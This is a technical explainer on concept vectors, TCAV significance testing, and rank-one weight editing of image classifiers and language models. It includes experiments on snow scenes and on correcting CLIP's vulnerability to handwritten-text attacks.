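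Many of Kim and colleagues' scores for two ImageNet networks were unsurprising, such as those showing that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others pointed to spurious features, such as arms for "dumbbell" and women for "apron". In the network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of more severe cases had a fairly high score for the mild grade, which may explain why the network often graded mild cases as moderate.

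Kim and colleagues also tested the TCAV score on networks for which they roughly knew which concept mattered. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in them. The networks differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption in their training pictures. A network that relies on captions should do badly without them, so accuracy on uncaptioned pictures indicated what each network used. The TCAV scores agreed with this measure. All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the image. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the score for the image concept. The published comparison covers only two classes and two very different concepts, so it does not show that the score can distinguish a car from the road beneath it.

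### What the significance test leaves open

Even random photographs produce a vector, and therefore a TCAV score, so Kim and colleagues test whether a concept's score is meaningful. They fit the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a fresh set of random negative images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless vector. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

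With 500 runs, however, even a very small difference passes the significance test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. An average of 0.53 is then more than three standard errors from 0.5 and counts as significant, even though the classifier's sensitivity to the concept is negative almost as often as it is positive.

Pfau and colleagues tried the test on pairs that seemed unrelated: colours with "apron", and textures with "great white shark". Every combination came out as significant. They recommend a permutation test instead, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "concept" and "no concept" among the example images, fits a vector to the shuffled labels and computes its score. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose score is at least as extreme as the real vector's. With their own measure of sensitivity,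 the permutation test gave false positives in 5% of the colour cases and 13% of the texture cases, and in none after they corrected for the number of tests.

Most of the improvement came from the permutation test. For the shark textures, before any correction, Pfau and colleagues' sensitivity measure gave 93% false positives with a t-test. The measure of Kim and colleagues still gave 60% with a permutation test, so the choice of measure also mattered. These percentages come from a few colours and textures at five layers. Some of the positives may not be errors, since Pfau and colleagues chose the pairs of concepts and classes by intuition, and the network may use colour to recognise aprons.

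Neither test can detect a vector that is consistently wrong. Pahde and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that has two inputs and weights (1, −1). The concept moves the inputs along (1, 1), at right angles to the weights, so it cannot change the output and the classifier's sensitivity to it should be zero. They added noise and rotated its direction. The sensitivity along the difference-of-means vector stayed at zero, but the sensitivity along the separating vector changed with the angle of the noise.

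The earlier example of cars and brightness shows how such a result can pass the t-test. In that example, a car moves the activations along (1, 0), and the separating vector is (0.78, −0.62). If a class's score is the second activation, which responds to brightness and not to cars, then its sensitivity for every image is 0 along the signal direction but −0.62 along the separating vector. The separating vector therefore gives a TCAV score of 0. New negative images would give nearly the same vector, so the result would pass the t-test and wrongly suggest that cars count against the class. An estimated difference-of-means vector would lie so close to (1, 0) that its sensitivity would be slightly positive in some runs and slightly negative in others, giving an average score near 0.5.

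A vector can also pass both tests if it mainly represents something that often appears with the concept. If most of the positive images for "car" show a road, the road influences the vector in all 500 runs. Shuffling the labels breaks the association with roads as well as the one with cars, so a vector that mainly represents roads can still stand out from the shuffled ones.

Pahde and colleagues tested trained networks on computer-drawn birds, where a single part defines each class. They measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. Because the networks have to use the part, the correct distance was the maximum, 0.5. The difference-of-means vectors reached it in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the separating vectors did not fully show the dependence. In ResNet18, all the vectors reached the maximum, but this probably doesn't show that they all represent the part correctly. Little follows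 that network's last convolutional layer except pooling and one linear layer, and Pfau and colleagues' argument implies that almost any vector would get an extreme score there.

### Taking larger steps

Concept sensitivity describes the effect of an infinitely small step, but an edit may move the activations a long way. In the zebra example, the image with activations (1, 1) has a class score of 2 and a sensitivity of 1.0. Moving its activations a distance t along the vector changes the score to 2 + t − 0.48t². The score rises at first, consistent with the positive sensitivity, but returns to 2 at a distance of about 2.1 and falls to −5 at a distance of 5.

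Pfau and colleagues therefore measure the change over a finite distance:

s(x) = pₖ(f(x) + αv) − pₖ(f(x))

Here pₖ is the softmax probability of class k and α is the step length, which they set to 10 in their main experiments. They tested the measure on pictures of lymph node tissue, after raising the contrast of the cancerous examples so that a network would learn contrast as a spurious feature. To find out how much each prediction really depended on contrast, they changed the contrast of the test picture by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed.

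When two of these pictures were compared, the finite step identified the more sensitive one 92% of the time and the derivative 45%, slightly worse than guessing. These figures exaggerate the difference because they come from the layer where the derivative did worst. At three other layers, the derivative was right in 68 to 70% of pairs and the finite step in 83 to 91%. Step length doesn't explain the whole gap, since a step of only 0.1 still ordered 81% of pairs correctly at the first layer. The finite-step measure uses probabilities while the derivative uses raw class scores, which may explain some of the rest.

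The finite step was much less accurate for textures. On pictures of clothing with altered surfaces, it ordered 64% of pairs correctly, and the derivative ordered 53% correctly. Pfau and colleagues compared the activations before and after each alteration and found that the changes did not share a common direction. By their measure, the best single direction captured 24 to 44% of the change for textures, depending on the layer, but up to 84% for contrast. If stripes move the activations of a shirt and a shoe in different directions, no single vector can represent both changes, and a longer step does not help.

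Long steps can also produce activations that no real image would cause. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, limit the steps for this reason. They start with a misclassified image and look for the concepts that, when added to or removed from its activations, would correct the prediction. With cᵢ as the vector for concept i and wᵢ as the amount of it to add, the method minimises

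L(y, h(f(x) + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)) + λ₁ Σᵢ |wᵢ| + λ₂‖w‖

The first term, L, is large when the probability of the correct class y is low. The other two penalise large weights and push most of them to zero, so the explanation involves only a few concepts. Abid and colleagues scale each vector so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept found in its example images. Constraints prevent the method from adding a concept that the image already shows, removing one that is absent, or exceeding the amounts in the examples.

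They tested this on 20 networks, each trained on five kinds of animal. In every training set, one animal appeared only with a particular concept, such as dogs with snow. They then took misclassified pictures of that animal without the concept and checked whether the concept was among the three with the highest weights. It was among them in 95% of cases on average, compared with 4% for control networks trained without the association and 2% for concepts chosen at random. The low figure for the control networks matters because adding a concept typical of a class might correct an error that had some other cause.

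A simpler version that tries one large step for each concept separately found the companion in 91% of cases. Searching for a combination of concepts therefore adds little accuracy, although the limits on the weights prevent explanations such as adding water to a picture that already contains it. Ranking concepts by their derivative succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. Abid and colleagues point out that the derivative was not designed to explain single images. They also cut the network just before its last linear layer, where the derivative of a class score is the same for every image.

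The method can only return concepts for which someone has built a vector. When the right concept was missing from the collection of about 170, it returned related ones. The method has also produced plausible results on medical images, where nobody knew the answer in advance. A skin-disease network was trained on 259 pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin but only 24 on dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified test pictures of the condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would help most. This result fits the imbalance in the training data, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with the 20 networks.

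### Changing the image itself

All the tests above depend on the concept vector, so their results are misleading if the vector represents the wrong thing. Santurkar and colleagues avoid this problem with a three-step procedure that changes the concept in the image.

1. An existing segmentation network marks the pixels that show the concept, such as grass. Santurkar and colleagues count the concept as present if it covers at least 100 pixels.
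2. A style-transfer network repaints those pixels in another texture or colour while keeping their outlines. The researchers chose 14 styles, including snow, graffiti and wood, with three sample images for each.
3. The classifier labels the original and altered images. The drop in its accuracy, calculated separately for each class, measures how much it depends on the concept.

Restyling grass lowered VGG16's accuracy on "croquet ball" by 25% but did not change its accuracy on "collie". A network can therefore rely on grass for one class and not for another, even though both often appear on lawns. The effect of restyling also differed between networks. Restyling trees lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on "three-toed sloth" by more than 30%, but VGG16's by less than 5%. Someone who found this rule in the ResNet-50 and then edited VGG16 would be correcting a dependence that VGG16 hardly has. Other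 rules linked "groom" to dresses and "race car" to roads.

A drop in accuracy can have causes other than reliance on the concept. Graffiti on a lawn looks strange, and the classifier may react to the strangeness rather than to the missing grass. The size of the drop also depends on the style. Graffiti and autumn colours lowered accuracy more across concepts than wood or metal did, and giving plants a floral texture lowered accuracy on "damselfly" 15% more than covering them in snow did. It is therefore safer to average over several styles and to compare classes, as with the croquet ball and the collie.

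The test can also miss a concept that the classifier does use. Restyled trees keep their shape, so a classifier that recognises trees by their outline would seem not to use them. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scores that are too small to alter the label. And because the test treats the network as a whole, it doesn't show which layer to edit.

### Whether the most readable layer is the one to edit

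One plausible choice is to edit the layer where a linear classifier detects the concept most accurately. Kim and colleagues used this accuracy to estimate where a network learns each concept. Colours were easy to detect at every layer, while objects and people became easier to detect in later ones. Accuracy therefore hardly narrows the choice of layer for a colour, but it favours late layers for an object. Santurkar and colleagues found that their edits to VGG16 corrected more errors when made in deeper layers, but they did not compare this with how accurately the concepts could be detected, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

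Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the underlying assumption more directly in a language model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they studied 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, such as the country where a university is located. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The more this raises the probability of the right answer, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

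They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of a single layer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing found the fact. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

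These figures call for some caution because the edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others. If so, the layer that carries a fact need not be the best one to edit.

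Later work on language models mostly supports this separation. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a concept is located. The researchers optimised edits at the components where earlier work had located truthfulness, and then at 16 randomly chosen components. The edits to the random components worked just as well, so the success of the first edits was not evidence that truthfulness was located in the components identified earlier.

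Two papers from 2026 compare reading a concept with changing it at different layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* studies models that handle several kinds of input. Adding a concept vector at the most readable layer had no more effect than adding a random direction. Adding vectors at several middle and late layers had an effect about 26 times as strong, though this compares one layer with many. *Stories in Space* reports that the effect of a separating vector added at one layer faded within a few layers, but lasted to the output when the researchers added the vector over a range of layers.

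*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, identifies four reasons why an edit at the right place can fail. One is that several layers may write the same information, so the others compensate when one is changed. Another is that some layers may oppose the ones that write the sign, and the edit leaves them untouched. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) provides some evidence that finding the right place can help. On one model, restricting training to the layers with a causal role met the researchers' criteria with 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. The researchers found no general rule across the five model families they tested.

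These findings do not apply directly to image classifiers. In VGG16, each layer receives information only from the one before it, so a concept cannot bypass an edited layer, although other channels in the same layer may still carry it. A ResNet has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Santurkar and colleagues note that a skip connection can weaken or cancel an edit made inside a block. They therefore edited only the last layer of each block, just before the addition, regardless of where a concept was easiest to read.

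It is therefore better to choose the layer by trying the edit at several layers. For each edit, Santurkar and colleagues compared layers on 30% of the altered images, kept the best settings, and reported results on the other 70%. Repeating the edit with a random direction would be a useful control. If the random direction worked equally well, the improvement would not be evidence that the concept vector had identified the rule.

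## Rewriting a layer's weights so that one concept is processed as another

Santurkar and colleagues adapted a method for editing picture generators to change what a classifier's layer outputs when a chosen concept, such as a wooden wheel, enters it. Bau and colleagues, who worked on the generators, found that adjusting all of a network's weights to reproduce a few corrected outputs, with a penalty for changes to other outputs, lets the network copy the appearance of the new examples without learning a general rule. They therefore adjusted only one layer and compared that layer's output activations instead of the finished pictures. They also allowed the layer's weights to change in only one direction, which they derived by treating the layer as a memory.

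### One exemplar, from mask to new weights

Suppose a classifier recognises a photograph of a car with a standard wheel but fails on an altered copy with a wooden wheel. The edit uses this pair as its exemplar.

1. Mark the wheel's pixels and shrink the mask to the layer's grid. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16 the grid is 14 by 14, so each position corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A wheel 48 pixels wide covers about nine positions.
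2. Pass the altered image through the network up to the layer. At each marked position, record the vector entering the layer. These vectors are the keys, k*.
3. Pass the original image through the network up to and including the layer. At the same positions, record the vector leaving the layer. These are the values, v*.
4. Change the layer's weights so that it turns each k* into the matching v*, while its output for other keys changes as little as possible.

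If the edit worked perfectly, the layer would output for the wooden wheel what it used to output for the standard one. The later layers, which are unchanged, would then process it as a standard wheel. The edit should also work for a truck with a wooden wheel if that wheel produces a similar key. But the method can only reuse a response that the classifier already has, so it wouldn't help if standard wheels didn't affect the classifier's predictions.

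The same arrangement can make a classifier ignore a spurious patch. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) take the keys from an image containing the patch and the values from a clean version of the image. The edited layer should then respond to the patch as it would to whatever the patch covers.

The mask selects positions in the grid, but each key depends on many more pixels than those in the block at its position. A key entering VGG16's last convolutional layer can depend on an area of 164 by 164 pixels, more than half of the image. The keys at the wheel may therefore also contain information about the car's body and the road.

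### A layer as a memory of keys and values

Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson independently described the linear associative memory in the 1970s, a matrix W that stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key k and a value v. Multiplying W by a key returns its value, v = Wk. Bau and colleagues hypothesise that each layer of a large convolutional network works this way. In their image generators, a key might represent the top of a tower, and its value determines what the network generates there.

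The memory is simplest when all keys have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Its matrix is then

W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

where vᵢkᵢᵀ is the matrix whose entries are the products of each number in vᵢ with each number in kᵢ. Multiplying W by one of the keys returns exactly its value, because the products with all the other keys are zero. One can add or replace a pair without affecting the others.

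If each key has 512 numbers, the layer can store at most 512 such pairs. ImageNet's 50,000 test images produce 9.8 million keys at VGG16's last convolutional layer, so most of them must overlap. At best, a single matrix W minimises the total squared error, Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖². Overlap also makes editing difficult, because changing the output for one key changes it for every key not at right angles to the edit.

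In a 3 × 3 convolution, the vector at one position affects the output at nine positions. Bau and colleagues treat these nine effects as one long value. For a layer with 512 input channels and 256 output channels, they rearrange the weights into a matrix with 2,304 rows (256 × 9) and 512 columns. VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 output channels, so its matrix would have 4,608 rows. The rearrangement doesn't change the layer's computation, so the output at any position is still a sum of contributions from nine neighbouring keys.

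The memory view therefore works best when neighbouring positions have little influence on each other. Bau and colleagues checked for such influence by rendering small patches of activations in isolation and comparing them with patches cut from complete pictures. In StyleGANv2, one of their generators, the match was good enough at layers 6 to 11. This is not direct evidence that the view suits classifiers, which produce no pictures to compare.

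### The change that least disturbs other keys

The best weight change is easiest to derive for a single key and a layer that only multiplies by W. Let r = v* − Wk* be the required change in the output for k*, and let the new weights be W + Δ. Then Δ must satisfy Δk* = r. The output for any other key k changes by Δk, which should be small.

To measure this disturbance, let C be the average of kkᵀ over many ordinary keys. C is called the second-moment matrix, and each of its entries is the average product of two activations. If δ is one row of Δ, written as a column, the average squared change in the corresponding output is δᵀCδ. Each row has its own target, the matching entry rᵢ of r, so the rows can be solved separately:

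minimise δᵀCδ, subject to δᵀk* = rᵢ

At the minimum, the gradient 2Cδ must be a multiple of k*. Otherwise a small change to δ could reduce the disturbance and still meet the target. It follows that δ is a multiple of C⁻¹k*, and the target determines which multiple:

δ = rᵢ C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Stacking the rows gives the new weights:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This is a rank-one update: every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector. That vector depends on the key and on C, but not on the new value. Bau and colleagues can compute C once for a layer and reuse it for every edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the same closed formula for the fully connected layers of a language model, as part of the editing method ROME. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text, while Santurkar and colleagues compute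 it from the keys of test images.

Bau and colleagues minimise the error on the stored values, which gives the same answer as the derivation above if the original weights already minimised that error. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) compares the layer's new outputs with its old ones, as the derivation does, so it does not matter how well the original weights stored those values.

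The condition that k* must produce exactly v* can also be relaxed. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, both aim to store the new value while preserving other outputs, but ROME enforces the new value exactly and MEMIT only penalises deviations from it. For one key and squared errors, the penalty makes the update smaller without changing its direction, because the denominator increases from k*ᵀC⁻¹k* to λ + k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, where λ is the weight on preserving other outputs.

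A layer with two input activations illustrates the effect of C. Let C have 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, so the activations tend to rise and fall together, and let k* = (1, 0). Then C⁻¹k* = (1, −0.8)/0.36 and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1/0.36. Dividing the first by the second gives u = (1, −0.8), and the update adds (u · k)r to the output for any key k. A simpler update could use k* in place of u, which would also give k* the right value.

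| Key | Share of r added when using u | Share of r added when using k* |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), a common key | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0, 1), a less common key | −0.8 | 0 |

If r has length one, the average squared disturbance is uᵀCu, which is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36 for the first update and 1 for the second. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged and the new value for (1, 0) is (1, 1). Then r = (0, 1), and the first update gives a weight matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.2). This matrix sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) and changes the output for the common key only from (1, 1) to (1, 1.2).

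The last row of the table shows a drawback of this protection. The key (0, 1) receives most of the change in the opposite direction, although the simpler update would not have affected it. Minimising the average disturbance favours common keys, so an edit can have a small average effect and still greatly alter the output for unusual images.

The formula requires C to have an inverse, which it lacks if the ordinary keys have no component in some direction. Yang and colleagues warn that a new key with a component in such a direction can make the edit disrupt existing associations. They argue that this is a risk when adapting a classifier to unfamiliar images, but not when correcting its response to patches from its training images, as long as C includes keys from those patches.

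Their warning needs qualifying, because if k* has a component that none of the keys used to compute C share, an update along that component alone can give k* its new value without affecting those keys. The danger is to keys outside that sample, about which C contains no information. The numerical problem is easier to manage. *Edit at your own risk* (2023), which tests edited classifiers on shifted data, notes that a least-squares solver can find C⁻¹k* without inverting the matrix. It also tests an alternative that optimises a low-rank weight change directly, without computing C, and so loses the protection that C provides.

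### Detecting with one vector and adding another

The vector C⁻¹k* has the form of a linear discriminant, a classical formula for separating two groups of points. If the groups have means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the discriminant is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). When the ordinary keys average zero, C is their covariance matrix, and C⁻¹k* is the discriminant between them and a group with the same covariance centred on k*.

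In most classifiers the keys come out of a ReLU, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so their average μ is above zero. In that case C = Σ + μμᵀ, and working out the inverse gives

C⁻¹k* = Σ⁻¹(k* − cμ)

where c is a single number that depends on k*, μ and Σ. This is still a discriminant, except that a scaled version of the mean replaces the mean itself. The edit therefore detects the concept with a kind of separating vector. This connection is an inference from the two formulas, and neither Bau and colleagues nor Santurkar and colleagues present the edit in this way. Their method does not train a separate concept classifier or require a labelled set of negative examples, because the ordinary keys in C take the place of the negative set.

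The weight edit uses the separating vector only for detection and adds a different vector to the output. In the linear case, the added vector is v* − Wk*, the layer's output for the standard wheel minus its output for the wooden wheel at the same position. Because this is the difference within a matched pair, it follows the signal direction for turning a wooden wheel into a standard one. The example above uses the same numbers as the earlier one with cars and brightness, where (1, −0.8) was good at detecting a car but did not describe how a car changes the activations.

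The exemplar isolates the wheel better in the added vector, v* − Wk*, than in the detecting vector, C⁻¹k*. The two photographs share the car's body and the road, so these largely cancel in the subtraction. They do not cancel in k*, which comes from the altered image alone. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the influence of patterns that are common across all images, but some of the car's body may be unusual enough to remain. The edit may then respond more strongly to wooden wheels on cars than on scooters. Exemplars with different backgrounds would help, because their keys would share the wheel but less of everything else.

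A linear update also has no threshold. Unlike a concept classifier, which makes a yes-or-no decision, the edit adds some multiple of r to the layer's output for every key that is not at right angles to C⁻¹k*. For instance, a wooden table's key may partly resemble the wooden wheel's, so the table would receive part of the change meant for wheels.

### From one key to a whole wheel

A wheel covers several positions, and its rim, spokes and hub produce different keys. Santurkar and colleagues summarise the keys by their top eigenvector, d, which is the unit vector along which the sum of the keys' squared projections is largest. They use C⁻¹d as the direction for the whole edit. The length of d doesn't matter because the optimisation sets the size of the change.

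Bau and colleagues first whiten the keys, multiplying them by C^(−1/2) so that ordinary keys vary equally in every direction. They then find the top eigenvector of the whitened keys and multiply it by C^(−1/2) again. With only one key, this gives C⁻¹k*, as before. With several, whitening gives more weight to the keys that least resemble ordinary ones.

Suppose the masked keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with the same C as before. Their top eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.62), and multiplying it by C⁻¹ gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.36). With whitening, the direction is proportional to (1, −0.70), much closer to the (1, −0.8) that the unusual key, (1, 0), would give by itself. The order of the two operations therefore affects the edit. However, Santurkar and colleagues adapted parts of their code from the earlier project, so their implementation may be closer to that of Bau and colleagues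 than the descriptions suggest.

Some of the keys that determine the direction can come from pictures other than the one that supplies the new value. In the interface Bau and colleagues built for their generators, a user copies an object, such as a hat, pastes it onto one horse's head, and then marks the heads of several other horses. The keys at all the marked positions determine the direction. Classifier edits can similarly combine several exemplars.

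With a single direction, the linear update adds a multiple of the same vector at every position, which may be too restrictive if the rim and the hub need different corrections. Bau and colleagues' method can use more directions by keeping more eigenvectors. They used one direction to replace domes with trees and ten to replace domes with spires. Adding directions lets the edit fit its examples more closely, but also gives it more ways to change the layer's output for other keys.

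### Fitting the change when the layer is not linear

Santurkar and colleagues treat a convolution, the batch normalisation after it and the ReLU as one layer. During training, batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel using the averages and spreads of the current batch of images. In a finished classifier these numbers are usually fixed, so the step multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. The derivation above handles the output channels separately, and rescaling them would not change the direction C⁻¹k*.

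The ReLU is what rules out the closed formula. If v* is zero in some channel, any negative number before the ReLU produces it, so the required change is no longer a single vector. Santurkar and colleagues keep the direction from the linear case and search for the best vector Λ to go with it:

minimise over Λ: Σ ‖v* − f(k*; W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ)‖

Here f(k; W) is the whole layer's output for key k and weights W, and the sum runs over the masked positions. For VGG16's last convolutional layer, Λ has 4,608 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million weights in the full matrix. The search uses Adam, a standard form of gradient descent.

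Bau and colleagues justify keeping the direction by noting that it depends only on the keys, which enter the layer before any of the non-linear steps. This is a good reason to use it, but it does not guarantee the least disturbance after the ReLU. A large change to a negative number may have no effect on the output, while a small change to a positive number always passes through. C measures disturbance before the ReLU, so it does not account for this difference.

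Gradient descent also can't switch on a channel that is negative before the ReLU at every masked position of the wooden wheel, even if the channel responds strongly to standard wheels. A tiny change to the channel's weights leaves its output at zero, so the gradient is zero as well. This is less likely to happen when a wheel covers several positions, since the channel may be active at one of them.

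For most of their edits, Bau and colleagues adjust all the layer's weights by gradient descent instead of optimising Λ directly. Every ten steps, they remove the part of the change that lies outside the permitted directions. An edit takes 2,001 steps, or about eight seconds on one graphics processor. An edit that made generated faces smile changed the rest of the picture by 0.04 on a perceptual scale with this restriction on direction, and by 0.30 without it.

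### Skip connections in residual networks

In a residual network, a skip connection adds a block's input x to the output of its layers, F(x), so the block outputs x + F(x). Editing those layers changes only F(x).

For example, suppose each position holds one number. A standard wheel enters the block as 2 and the layers add 3, giving 5, while a wooden wheel enters as 1 and the layers add 1, giving 2. If an edit makes the layers add 3 for the wooden wheel too, the block outputs 4 instead of 5, because the skip connection still carries the wooden wheel's input past the edit, and that input is 1 lower than the standard wheel's. The layers would have to add 4 to reach 5.

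If an earlier layer in the block is edited, the remaining layers process the changed value before the addition and may weaken it. Santurkar and colleagues avoid this by editing only the block's last layer, but the skip connection still carries information about the wooden wheel. Even if the edit perfectly matches values taken from before the addition, the difference between the block's inputs remains.

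Even with this restriction, one still has to choose which block to edit. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of an edit to a ResNet-18 varied widely between layers, and they select the layer automatically. They move gradually from the corrupted image to the clean one and calculate how much each layer's activations contribute to the change in the prediction. They combine this with C⁻¹k* into a score for each layer, edit the layer with the highest score, and repeat the calculation on the edited network. The score is based on the effect of a very small weight change, so the ranking may be wrong when the edit has to be large.

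### How the edit differs from fine-tuning

Santurkar and colleagues compare their method with two forms of fine-tuning. Local fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of a single layer, and global fine-tuning also adjusts every layer after it. Both train the classifier to give the altered photograph its class label, "car". The edit's objective compares activations only at the positions of the wheel and contains no label or class score.

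Fine-tuning can therefore succeed on the exemplars by treating wood as a sign of a car, whereas the edit has to reproduce the values of a standard wheel, regardless of what those values contribute to each class. Santurkar and colleagues still use labels to choose the layer and other settings, comparing them by how many altered images the edited classifier labels correctly.

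## What the weight-rewriting experiments found

Santurkar and colleagues tested their edits on two small sets of real photographs and on a large collection of images that they altered by computer. The photographs are closer to practical use, but the altered images cover many concepts and so allow a broader comparison with fine-tuning.

### Vehicles in the snow

VGG16 often mislabels vehicles and other road objects in snow. For example, it labeled a motor scooter as a snowmobile and a traffic light as a snowplow. To correct this, Santurkar and colleagues took one ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and covered the road with a snow texture. Using only the original and altered images, they edited one layer so that it would process snow the way it processes road.

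They tested the edited network on real Flickr photographs of seven classes in snow: racing car, army tank, fire engine, car wheel, traffic light, school bus and scooter. They had about 20 photographs for each class except "traffic light", which had 9. The edit's target class, "police van", is not among the seven, so any improvement had to carry over to other classes. The edit consistently raised accuracy across several classes. Fine-tuning on the same exemplar did not raise it, whether it adjusted one layer or that layer and all later ones.

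A bar chart shows the published gains, with one group of bars per class, but each bar is imprecise because it is based on few photographs. One more correct answer raises accuracy by 5 percentage points in a class with 20 photographs, and by 11 points for traffic lights, which have fewer. The consistency of the gains across classes is therefore better evidence than the height of any one bar. The exemplar contained pasted snow and the test photographs contained real snow, which also counts in the edit's favour.

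Santurkar and colleagues also tested the edit on the images it would be expected to harm most, the 246 ImageNet test images in which a segmentation network found snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or from 227 correct answers to 224. They concluded that the edit does not affect such images disproportionately.

The sample is too small to settle this. A loss of 1.2 percentage points is almost five times the 0.25% accepted for ordinary test accuracy, but it amounts to only three images. If the edit spoiled exactly three of the 227 correct predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of damage runs from about 0.3% to 4%. The two accuracies also give only the net change, so if the edit corrected any of the 19 images that were wrong before, it spoiled more than three others.

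### A paper reading "iPod"

The second test used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP converts images and text into the same kind of vector and classifies an image by picking the class name whose vector is closest to the image's, so it needs no training on labelled examples of those classes. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that CLIP is easy to mislead with a typographic attack, in which someone attaches a written word to an object. If the word is "iPod", CLIP may classify the object as an iPod.

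Santurkar and colleagues reproduced the attack on six household objects, including a teapot, a mug, a pot and a roll of toilet paper. They used a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 and edited it to process the word "iPod" as a blank area. They tested two exemplars separately: a real photograph of a teapot with the handwritten word, paired with a copy in which a white patch covered the writing, and an ImageNet photograph of a can opener with the typed word pasted on. Editing with either one corrected all the errors. The can opener is the stricter test because the six objects include a teapot.

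Global fine-tuning also corrected many of the errors, but only with certain settings, and it caused other problems. In some cases the classifier began to associate the word "iPod" with the class of the fine-tuning picture. In others, it became less accurate on ordinary pictures of iPods. Both changes are easy ways for the network to fit the training label. If the training picture shows a can opener with "iPod" on it, the network can learn to treat the word as a sign of a can opener, or it can lower the score for "iPod" on every image. The edit uses no label, so it doesn't encourage either change.

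With only six photographs, however, even six successes out of six give a 95% lower confidence bound of about 61% on the true success rate. All six photographs also carried the same word, and an attacker could write a different one. The experiment therefore shows that one exemplar can remove the influence of one spurious feature, but a defence against typographic attacks would need to do more.

These attacks still work. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies them on household robots and cites SCAM, a collection of real-world attacks that reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. The SCAM results indicate that computer-made attacks closely resemble handwritten ones, which makes it less surprising that a typed exemplar was enough. According to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), models that use CLIP's vision network, such as LLaVA, will probably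 inherit its weakness.

Later defences try to reduce the influence of written text in general. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes three of them. One applies a learned transformation to CLIP's output. Another, PAINT, fine-tunes the network on synthetic attacks and then mixes the new weights with the old ones. Defense-Prefix keeps the weights unchanged and inserts a learned token before each class name. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the components of CLIP that make it sensitive to text and suppresses them while the network runs, without fine-tuning.

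### The large synthetic test

For a broader test, Santurkar and colleagues used the same image alterations they had used for diagnosis. Each test case paired a concept with a style, such as wheels with wood. They edited VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet or on Places-365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. For each case, they picked a target class at random and took either 3 or 10 exemplars from it. The other altered images with the same concept came from all classes. They used some of these as validation images to choose the settings and the rest to measure the result.

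They counted only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the alteration, because an edit that makes wooden wheels look standard can't be expected to fix errors with other causes. If D is this set of images, the score is

errors corrected = [N_pre(D) − N_post(D)] / N_pre(D)

where N_pre(D) and N_post(D) are the numbers of altered images that the classifier gets wrong before and after the edit. Suppose wooden wheels cause 100 errors. An edit that fixes 30 of them and makes 5 new ones leaves 75 errors, for a score of 25%. If it fixes 30 and makes 50 new ones, the score is −20%. The score can't exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit.

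Editing reduced errors in classes other than the target class, often by more than 20 percentage points, even with three exemplars. It also helped with versions of the style that were not in the exemplars, such as a different wood texture. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the target class but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. Every method had to stay within the 0.25% limit on lost accuracy.

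The gains in other classes are the best evidence that the edit changes how a network processes a concept. But a reduction of 20 or 30 percentage points leaves most of the errors in place, so wooden wheels still cause the edited network to misclassify many images.

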